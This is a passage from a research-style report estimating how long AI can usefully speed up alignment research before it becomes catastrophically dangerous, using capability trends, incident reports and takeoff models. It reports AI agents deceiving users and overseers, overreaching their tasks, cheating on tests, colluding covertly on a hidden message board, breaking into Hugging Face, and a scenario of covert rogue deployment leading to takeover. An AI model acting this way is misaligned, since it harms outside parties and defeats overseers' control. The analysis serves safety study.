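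Evaluators have trouble replacing tests quickly enough. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it. Under the trend AISI estimated in February, hacking time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in those five months. Kinniment and colleagues found that research skills were also becoming harder to measure as they improved.

A model can also fail a test that it could pass under other conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's time horizons have the same weakness, because AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. A developer that finds no dangerous ability under such limits still needs to allow for the possibility that a more determined user might find one.

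### Which abilities came first

The table dates each ability by the earliest model or assessment with good evidence for it. The true dates could be earlier, especially for research, because few people had tried comparable experiments on older models.

| Ability | Earliest good evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule it out | A precaution, with few published figures since |
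| Alignment experiments with a reliable score | February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out | Weak human competition |
| Starting a minimal rogue deployment | February to March 2026 | METR judged it plausible but did not see one |
| Breaking into a weakly defended network | April 2026, with Mythos Preview | The network had a deliberate way in |
| Doubling the pace of AI research | Plausible by July 2026 | METR and Anthropic disagreed |
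| Reviewing conceptual arguments | August 2026, when Opus 5 scored 73.6 of a possible 91 or so | Judging an argument is easier than producing one |
| Breaking into a well-defended network | After July 2026, with GPT-6 Astra | No security team, and a head start |
| Leading open-ended research | Not yet shown | Experts graded only two papers |
| Keeping a rogue deployment going | Not shown by March 2026 | Later models are much more capable |
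| Sabotage on a catastrophic scale | Judged unlikely for models up to July 2026 | The methods might not detect it |

AI became useful for research experiments with a reliable score before it became dangerously autonomous. Opus 4.6 could do such experiments in February 2026, and in July METR still considered models too limited to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. For at least five months, people could therefore get some alignment research from AI without relying mainly on its alignment for safety.

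Skills have arrived in a less favourable order for the research that developers most need. Models became very good hackers before they could lead an open-ended project or devise useful new evaluations. The best current models look more like Model B in the earlier example of two models with the same average score. Model B was good at experiments and cyberattack but poor at conceptual research. Strong enough defences can keep such a model inside the window for experimental work, but they do not make it better at conceptual research.

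Nobody can yet tell whether conceptual research or lasting autonomy will arrive first. METR's study of rogue deployments ended in mid-March 2026, and at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons have doubled more than twice since. The later review covers models only up to July, before GPT-6 Astra showed it could break into a hardened network without a planted route. A developer using the newest models for alignment research should therefore not assume they are still too limited to be dangerous, and should test them again for autonomy and sabotage before giving them more freedom.

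## What deployed systems show about which risk comes first

Misuse, misalignment or social disruption could close the window first. Capability tests can't show which it will be, because real events also depend on who has access, what they want and how quickly anyone notices. By late 2026, criminals and spies had used AI in many attacks. The most alarming incident began inside OpenAI, where about 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to cooperate, and hundreds of them broke into another company's systems. The case for social disruption still rests mainly on argument.

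### What AI added to real attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until none of them detected it. People mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, and automatic rewriting removes much of that advantage.

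AI also lets a few people do what used to take a skilled team. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

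In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI to carry out an attack, rather than for their technical skill.

Anthropic picked the most notable cases it found, and it can only see how people use its own models. No one can rerun these attacks without AI to measure how much AI helped. Phishing, stolen passwords and custom malware are all older than language models, so AI's main contribution was speed, scale and a wider range of skills. The victims suffered serious harm, but nothing close to a global catastrophe.

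### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blames North Korea. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the hackers began in June. They used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

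Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the attack on Binance was one of the company's internal AI tools. The attackers used it on 20 October to help them reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps involved a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad software permission, and Segal said that "none of it required a model."

Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's view, because the hackers could have used AI to speed up steps they were able to do without it.

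AI may have played a larger part in two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026, which together took almost $600 million. According to the Miami Herald, the investigation firm TRM Labs thinks AI helped the hackers choose targets and design their attacks. TRM infers this from a sudden jump in sophistication, which is weaker evidence than a record of the hackers using a model. The Binance thieves took more than ten times as much with mostly familiar methods, so the size of a loss is a poor guide to how much AI contributed.

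### Agents that act against instructions

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the list shows what kinds of misbehaviour happen but not how often.

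Some incidents affect people who have nothing to do with AI. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that the company rated critical. An internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency in June, and OpenAI did not discover it until September. A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit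 fraudulent reports, so using one model to watch another is not a complete safeguard.

Anthropic bears some responsibility for Claude's break-ins during supposedly simulated tests, because it told Claude that it had no internet access when a misunderstanding with a partner had left that access open. Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because each case involved a single copy of Claude that kept working on its assigned exercise. Yet when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

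### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training began using an internal server meant for software packages as a message board for one another. They also used the server to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a server failure in July didn't know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

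The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which they must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents involved attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that scorer. She had expected to find that they were stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

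About 700 agents took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the total at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then went back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security systems issued an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

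Experts disagree about whether to call the system "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says the system had not gone rogue, because it cheated at the task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word is fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, even if the system had no malicious goals of its own.

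The agents' conduct is more worrying than the damage. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Other agents refused to join in, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Cotra doesn't think the agents were trying hard to hide from people, because they were trying to fool the scorer. But their methods could also have misled human investigators.

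OpenAI found several causes. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The company also had countermeasures it wasn't using. Its normal ChatGPT setup can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Wentworth pointed out this gap between what a company could do safely and what it actually does. Judged by what it actually did, OpenAI had gone past its safety range with a model it might have been able to contain.

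Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research to 7–13 July, a period that excluded most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI also failed to disclose an earlier episode at the time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

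After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A non-catastrophic incident can therefore give alignment researchers more time if developers respond to it.

### Why the two risks depend on different models

Misuse risk depends on the most capable model a malicious person can get. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 people have access, there is about a 0.1% chance that one of them would do so. If 100 million people have access, probably about 100 of them would. Vetting users lowers the risk further, but only while no one else can get the model.

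The attackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Attackers can also use access keys stolen from other customers. Over four days, one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

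Misalignment doesn't require a malicious user, so it can become dangerous as soon as a developer starts using a new model. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that companies use their most capable models internally, often months before releasing them. Agents running on those models have broad permissions and work on the systems that will produce the next generation of models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards.

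The delay between these two risks could be long. If a company uses a model internally for three months, and open-weight models trail released ones by four to seven months, anyone can download a comparable model seven to ten months after the company first had it. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons would grow roughly four- to sevenfold in that time. Criminals could be learning to use one generation of models while the leading developer already has far more capable agents.

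### Disruption without misaligned AI

AI could also close the window while doing what its users want. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo discusses the *AI 2040* scenario, in which only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A payment to citizens keeps them materially well off, but politics and ideology change enormously. No measured labour market looks like this. Such job losses would require AI that is cheap and reliable across most occupations, and they would show up in employment figures. They would not directly stop alignment research, though governments facing mass unemployment might have little attention left for it.

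But employment figures may be a late warning. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If that continues, a company could have AIs that are extremely capable researchers while most other workplaces have changed little.

Concentration of power could arrive before mass unemployment. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that even if a company aligned its AI successfully, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such a group could seize a country. Coup leaders usually need many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI that could do those people's work would remove this obstacle. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into a model, and exclusive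 access to the most powerful systems. Technical alignment does not prevent the first, since the AI would be following its controller's wishes.

A group that took power this way might continue alignment research to keep its own systems obedient. But it could shut out independent researchers, and nobody else could make it slow down.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no coup. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. People might find it hard to resist this change, because any company or country that kept relying on human labour could lose to a competitor that didn't. Alignment researchers could keep working throughout this process and still find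 that nobody had both the power and the incentive to use their results.

A political backlash or a war could also interrupt the research. If governments halted the training of stronger models but let researchers keep using existing ones, the window would stay open longer. If they closed data centres or an enemy destroyed them, alignment research would lose its AI help along with capabilities research. The *AI 2040* plan includes a threat of this kind, in which countries would destroy new data centres if their agreement to slow down collapsed. Fear of what a rival might build could be enough to cause such closures or attacks, even if nobody had built a particularly dangerous model.

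### How the endings compare

| Way the window could close | Capability it needs | Effect on alignment work | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Widely available AI that helps with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on vital systems | Harder in most cases, but a large enough catastrophe could end it | Smaller attacks for hacking, perhaps none for an engineered disease |
| Misalignment | Agents that can cooperate, hide and keep running without permission | Could end it, because people could not trust the systems doing the research | Several incidents in 2026, but perhaps few from agents that hide better |
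| Seizure of power | AI that can replace the people a coup depends on | Might continue, but only for the new rulers | Little, if the AI's loyalties are secret |
| Gradual loss of influence | AI that outcompetes people in most important roles | Harder, because people lose the power to act on the results | Years of it, without one obvious moment to respond |
| Mass unemployment | Cheap, reliable AI across most occupations | Harder, mainly through politics | Clear, in employment and wage figures |
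| Political halt or war | No fixed level | Depends on whether researchers keep their models and computing power | Public debate before a halt, but possibly none before an attack |

### The case for each coming first

Misuse can become a danger sooner because some people already want to do harm, and they can use models well behind the best. A single developer can release dangerous weights, and nobody can recall them. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. But so far the known attacks have mostly been theft and espionage, and alignment research can continue despite those. Misuse would close the window only if attackers caused far greater damage.

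Cotra makes the strongest case that misalignment comes first. In August 2026, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment. Those agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of its AI development, and later seize power more widely if governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover.

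That "halfway" is a personal impression, and there is no established scale for measuring it. The later steps also depend on people continuing to hand over work without finding the problem. OpenAI has tightened its controls since July and now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But Cotra's first step is close to what METR judged plausible, in a minimal form, in early 2026. Kokotajlo adds that a scheming AI might give no sign until it was too late, so an absence of further incidents would not be very reassuring.

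Disruption could come first because it doesn't depend on a technical failure or a criminal. Even if a company succeeded at alignment, its leaders would gain unusual power, possibly before the public knew how capable its systems were. This argument is strongest for a seizure of power, because gradual loss of influence and mass unemployment require AI to spread through the wider economy, which would probably take longer than its spread through an AI company.

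For alignment research, misalignment inside a leading developer currently looks like the most serious early threat. Misuse is already causing more harm outside AI companies, but misaligned agents running on models that outsiders have never seen could corrupt the research itself. At OpenAI, the warning signs existed for weeks before the people in charge understood them, so how long the window lasts in practice depends partly on how quickly a developer notices that its own agents have stopped following instructions.

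## How takeoff speed sets the length of the window

The length of the window depends on the gap in capability between AI that is useful for alignment research and AI that is catastrophically dangerous, and on how quickly AI crosses that gap. People at OpenAI took several weeks to understand what their agents were doing. A delay like that matters a great deal if the window lasts a few months, but little if it lasts three years.

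### A formula for the length

Suppose a model's time horizon has to double *n* times to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, and each doubling takes *d* months. The length of the window in months is then

*T* = *n* × *d*

Nobody knows which time horizons correspond to the two thresholds, so these numbers are only illustrative. Say the window opens at 40 hours, about a working week, and closes at 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, the rate METR measured in November 2026, the window lasts about 20 months. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, which makes the window about 39 months.

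Both results assume a steady pace. If each doubling instead takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before, the doublings take *d*, *dq*, *dq*² and so on, and the total is

*T* = *d*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*)

With a first doubling of 3.6 months and *q* = 0.8, the illustrative window lasts about 13 months. An unlimited number of doublings would take 18 months (3.6 ÷ 0.2), so raising the upper threshold would add at most about five months.

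Acceleration shortens the end of the window most, when developers have their best AI researchers and their most dangerous models. The last doubling before the upper threshold takes 3.6 months at a steady pace but about 1.3 months with *q* = 0.8. Acceleration also reduces the time that better countermeasures add. Countermeasures that doubled the upper threshold to 4,000 hours would add 3.6 months at a steady pace but only about one month with *q* = 0.8.

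Doublings could also take longer. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November measurement shows no slowdown yet. If a slowdown began now and each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the last, the illustrative window would last about 32 months.

### How AI labour could shorten each doubling

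The main reason to expect *q* to fall below 1 is the capabilities loop, in which better AI does more of the work of improving AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two influential analyses of this loop in 2025.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy model in which AI does all the research and the number of computer chips stays fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

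Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months and progress slows, but if it takes three, they need only a month and a half and progress speeds up. When each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and the workforce doubles, *q* is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. All the doublings together would then take at most eight months. Real progress would eventually run into physical limits.

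Eth and Davidson describe the balance between these two forces with a single number, *r*, the return to software research. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so

*q* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last. If it is below 1, each is longer.

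Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimization problem), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They adjust upward for improvements that these figures miss, such as better ways of using a finished model, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for experiments.

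The second analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also estimates how far software could improve before it reached its limits. The estimates of those limits are mostly based on guesses people gave in interviews. The paper's central estimate for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

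The next table applies some of these values to the illustrative window, always with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Return *r* | Source of the value | *q* | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Low end for fixed computing power, Eth and Davidson | 2.00 | About 15 years |
| 0.7 | Eth and Davidson's example of slowing progress | 1.35 | 45 months |
| 1 | Steady pace | 1.00 | 20 months |
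| 1.2 | Central estimate, Davidson and Houlden | 0.89 | 16 months |
| 2 | High end for fixed computing power, Eth and Davidson | 0.71 | 11 months |
| 4 | High end before that reduction | 0.59 | 8 months |

The table assumes that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the time horizon. Tadepalli's inputs suggest that this is roughly right at present, because efficiency doubles about 1.3 times a year and software progress adds about 1.3 doublings of the horizon a year. The table also assumes that AI does all the research, but the feedback loop is weaker while people still do much of it.

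But the first doubling could be much shorter than 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson imagine software doubling in about a month once AI could fully automate the research, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. Even with *r* = 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in a year. If the first doubling takes one month and later ones are steadily slower, the illustrative window lasts about 13 months, the same as with a first doubling of 3.6 months and *q* = 0.8. A window can therefore be short even if progress is slowing throughout.

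### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The usual objection to these models is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's computers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing power, so extra AI researchers achieve little without extra chips. Both results are uncertain because Whitfill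 and Wu had only rough data on computing power and wages.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers would find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could learn from small experiments too, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small experiments are less useful if important behaviour appears only in large models.

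Training takes time as well. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, the whole series takes at most 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the series takes at most eight months. A company can shorten its runs only by using up efficiency gains that could have made the next model more capable. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the rise to superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

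Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress that *r* combines. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress in capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding AI workers. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very productive at some tasks, but the tasks left to people still limit overall progress. A lasting acceleration needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

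His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above the threshold of 1 because efficiency grows only slightly faster than research effort. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. A return of 1.07 would shorten the illustrative window only from 20 months to about 18.

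The capability estimate looks too high. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and that METR's test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real AI research tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But poor judgement, rather than task length, held back the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so length is only part of what makes research hard for AI. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

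### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
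2. The effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks.
3. The effect of more capable AI on research productivity.

For the product to exceed 1, the third quantity has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own speed-up that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. The loop is therefore about three fifths as strong as it needs to be, though it has been getting stronger.

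Self-reports are weak evidence for the most important of the three quantities. Still, the result suggests that the recent fast pace depends heavily on growing budgets. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. If companies stopped adding computing power and nothing else changed, time horizons would double in almost eight months instead of the current 3.6.

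The loop might also speed up only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimize algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. The loop depends only on the narrow kind. If conceptual alignment research behaves like a broad capability, *q* could be well below 1 for the skills that make AI more powerful and close to 1 for the skill most needed for alignment. The window for conceptual research would then open late and close early.

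An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. A single *q* for the whole window is therefore a simplification, and a company that sees two short doublings in a row can't be sure that the next will be shorter still.

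### How much work fits into a month

Calendar time alone is a poor measure of how much alignment research the window allows. If 100,000 AIs worked as researchers for three months, they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. The roughly 600 people whom Transformer counted as working full time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025 would need about 42 years to do as much.

The AI researchers would make far less progress than that comparison suggests, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If each takes a week, only 13 fit one after another into three months, however many researchers there are. Faster thinking would speed up the work between experiments. Redwood Research suggests that AI about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, so one AI researcher could fit over seven years of thinking into those three months. But a training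 run on the same chips would take as long as before.

The square-root rule in Cotra's growth model roughly estimates the loss. A workforce of 100,000 is about 170 times as large as one of 600, so with no extra computing power, research would go about 13 times as fast. Three months would then produce a little over three years of progress at the 2025 pace. That would still be a huge gain, but it is less than a tenth of 42 years.

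People also have to check the results. In three months, 600 people can do 150 person-years of checking. If checking work takes 1% as long as doing it, they can check 15,000 of the 25,000 researcher-years, but only 1,500 if it takes 10% as long. A developer that found a reliable way to check work ten times faster could gain more from a short window than one that ran more copies of its model.

### What racing costs

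In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the length of the window to argue against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, each new model replaces the previous one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use AI at any given level of capability. They can then expect to have made less safety progress by the time AI reaches each level, and higher levels are usually more dangerous.

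In the formula, racing at twice the speed halves *d* and therefore *T*. Safety progress could fall by more than half, because competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities.

Supporters of fast development reply that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. More capable models are better research assistants and better subjects to study, since results from weak models may not hold for strong ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this view fairly, and the experiments with automated researchers give it some support.

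A company that develops AI more slowly passes through the same levels of capability but spends longer at each one. Suppose alignment research goes at its ordinary pace during the first doubling of the window, twice as fast during the second and four times as fast during the third. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the company gets 3.6 + 7.2 + 14.4, or about 25 months' worth of ordinary progress. If each takes 1.8 months, it gets about 13. Better models speed up research by the same factor at each level in both cases, but the faster company has half as long to use them, so it reaches the same capability with half as much alignment research done.

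The reply works better as an argument for reaching the lower threshold sooner. Before AI is much help, a year of waiting gives only a year of ordinary human research, but once AI speeds that research up five times, a year gives five times as much. A developer that could choose when to slow down would do better to do it inside the window. But moving fast before the window leaves less time to prepare countermeasures.

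AI hardly speeds up some of that preparation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and that institutions need time to adapt. An international agreement that takes two years to negotiate would fit into a 39-month window but not a 20-month one, unless governments had started negotiating before the window opened.

### The safety tax

Even a long window is not enough if staying safe takes more work than developers can do in it. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, calls the required investment in safety the "safety tax". This tax depends on how powerful the AI is and how confident people want to be that it is safe.

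Unlike progress in most technologies, progress in AI might change people's ability to bear such a tax, because AI might help them do research and negotiate treaties. Better solar panels, for example, don't help with either. The tax falls if developers automate safety research before capabilities research, and rises if they do the reverse. AI could also make a high tax easier to bear by helping companies or governments coordinate, provided the help comes before the tax peaks.

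Cotton-Barratt expects that peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. He thinks AI of roughly human ability has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because it would struggle to build its own power base or to hide inside a company that was looking for it. By the time AI is far beyond people, researchers should have worked out much of the theory for aligning it. In between, AI may have automated capabilities research at a superhuman level but not safety research.

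He wrote this in October 2024, and the Hugging Face incident has since shown that a company may not be looking as carefully as he assumed. The later fall in the tax is also uncertain, because it depends partly on AI becoming good at questions that people can't test directly, such as whether an informed person would regret what a future system does. Will Aldred, commenting on the essay, gave superintelligence only a 30% to 40% chance of having enough philosophical competence to avoid catastrophe, unless its developers made a special effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that a weaker kind of competence would be enough to build AI that does what people intend, and that developers could train for it on questions whose answers they already knew.

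If he is right about the peak, the tax may still be rising when the window closes. Research done during the window would then have to provide the safety needed after it closes.

### The tax as lead time

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, applies a similar idea to the period after a handoff. His tax is the effort needed to keep AI aligned and competent to manage the situation, relative to the effort needed to make it more capable. The tax could be close to zero if people had already found methods that keep working as AI improves, but it could also be ten times the effort spent on capabilities.

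Greenblatt also expresses the tax as the lead a developer needs over its rivals and other outside threats. For example, suppose a company could complete a takeoff in three months by putting all its effort into capabilities. If safety takes as much effort as capabilities, doing both takes six months, and the company needs a three-month lead over a rival that puts no effort into safety. If safety takes a third as much effort, the company needs a one-month lead. If it takes ten times as much, the company needs a 30-month lead.

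If safety work were just a matter of effort, a shorter takeoff would reduce the required lead in proportion. But if the work takes a fixed time, a shorter takeoff can increase the required lead. For example, a year of experiments that had to run one after another would fit into a 20-month window without any pause. In an eight-month window, the company would have to pause for four months to finish them, so it would need a four-month lead.

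Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that started out well aligned and competent would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about one month. They might not need the whole lead from the start, because they could gain time along the way, for instance by negotiating with rivals, sabotaging them or promoting better safety methods. He also expects abundant AI labour to benefit safety work more than capabilities work, which would lower the tax over time.

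His estimate applies only if the handoff begins well, and a developer would have to use some of its lead to make sure it did. A company with a three-month lead might spend two months testing and improving the AI, leaving one month for the AI to use. Greenblatt doubts anyone will know the right split in advance.

### Measured and guessed inputs

The length of the window depends on some quantities that researchers have measured and others that they have had to guess.

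| Input | Basis | Spread or main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | Measured, mostly on software tasks | 196 days for 2019–2025, but 131 days from 2023 |
| Software's share of that growth | Estimated from past models | 31% to 71% |
| Growth of research effort | Estimated from staff numbers | Staff totals include people who do no research |
| Improvement in algorithms | Estimated, with little data since 2024 | From about 3 to 10 times a year |
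| AI labour used for research | No public totals | OpenAI reports growth, but no amounts |
| Number of doublings in the window | Guessed | Depends on where both thresholds lie |
| Safety tax | Guessed | From almost nothing to many times the effort on capabilities |

Companies could fill some of these gaps. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces a lasting acceleration, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting figure, so outsiders can't tell how much AI labour that represents.

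The number of doublings is harder to estimate, because doublings may not be the right thing to count. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Going from one hour to two and going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 are both one doubling, but they could add very different amounts to a model's usefulness or danger.

Misjudging the upper threshold can matter as much as misjudging the speed of takeoff. If catastrophic risk became unmanageable at 200 hours instead of 2,000, the illustrative window would last about eight months even at today's pace.

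## Published forecasts of when the window opens and closes

Several forecasters have published dates for milestones near the two ends of the window, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of its length. None of them forecast the window itself, so matching their milestones to its opening and closing is an inference. The closest match for the opening is usually the automation of coding or AI research, although AI starts helping with some alignment research before then. The closest match for the closing is AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, or superintelligence if a forecast doesn't date that milestone.

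### AI 2027 and its revisions

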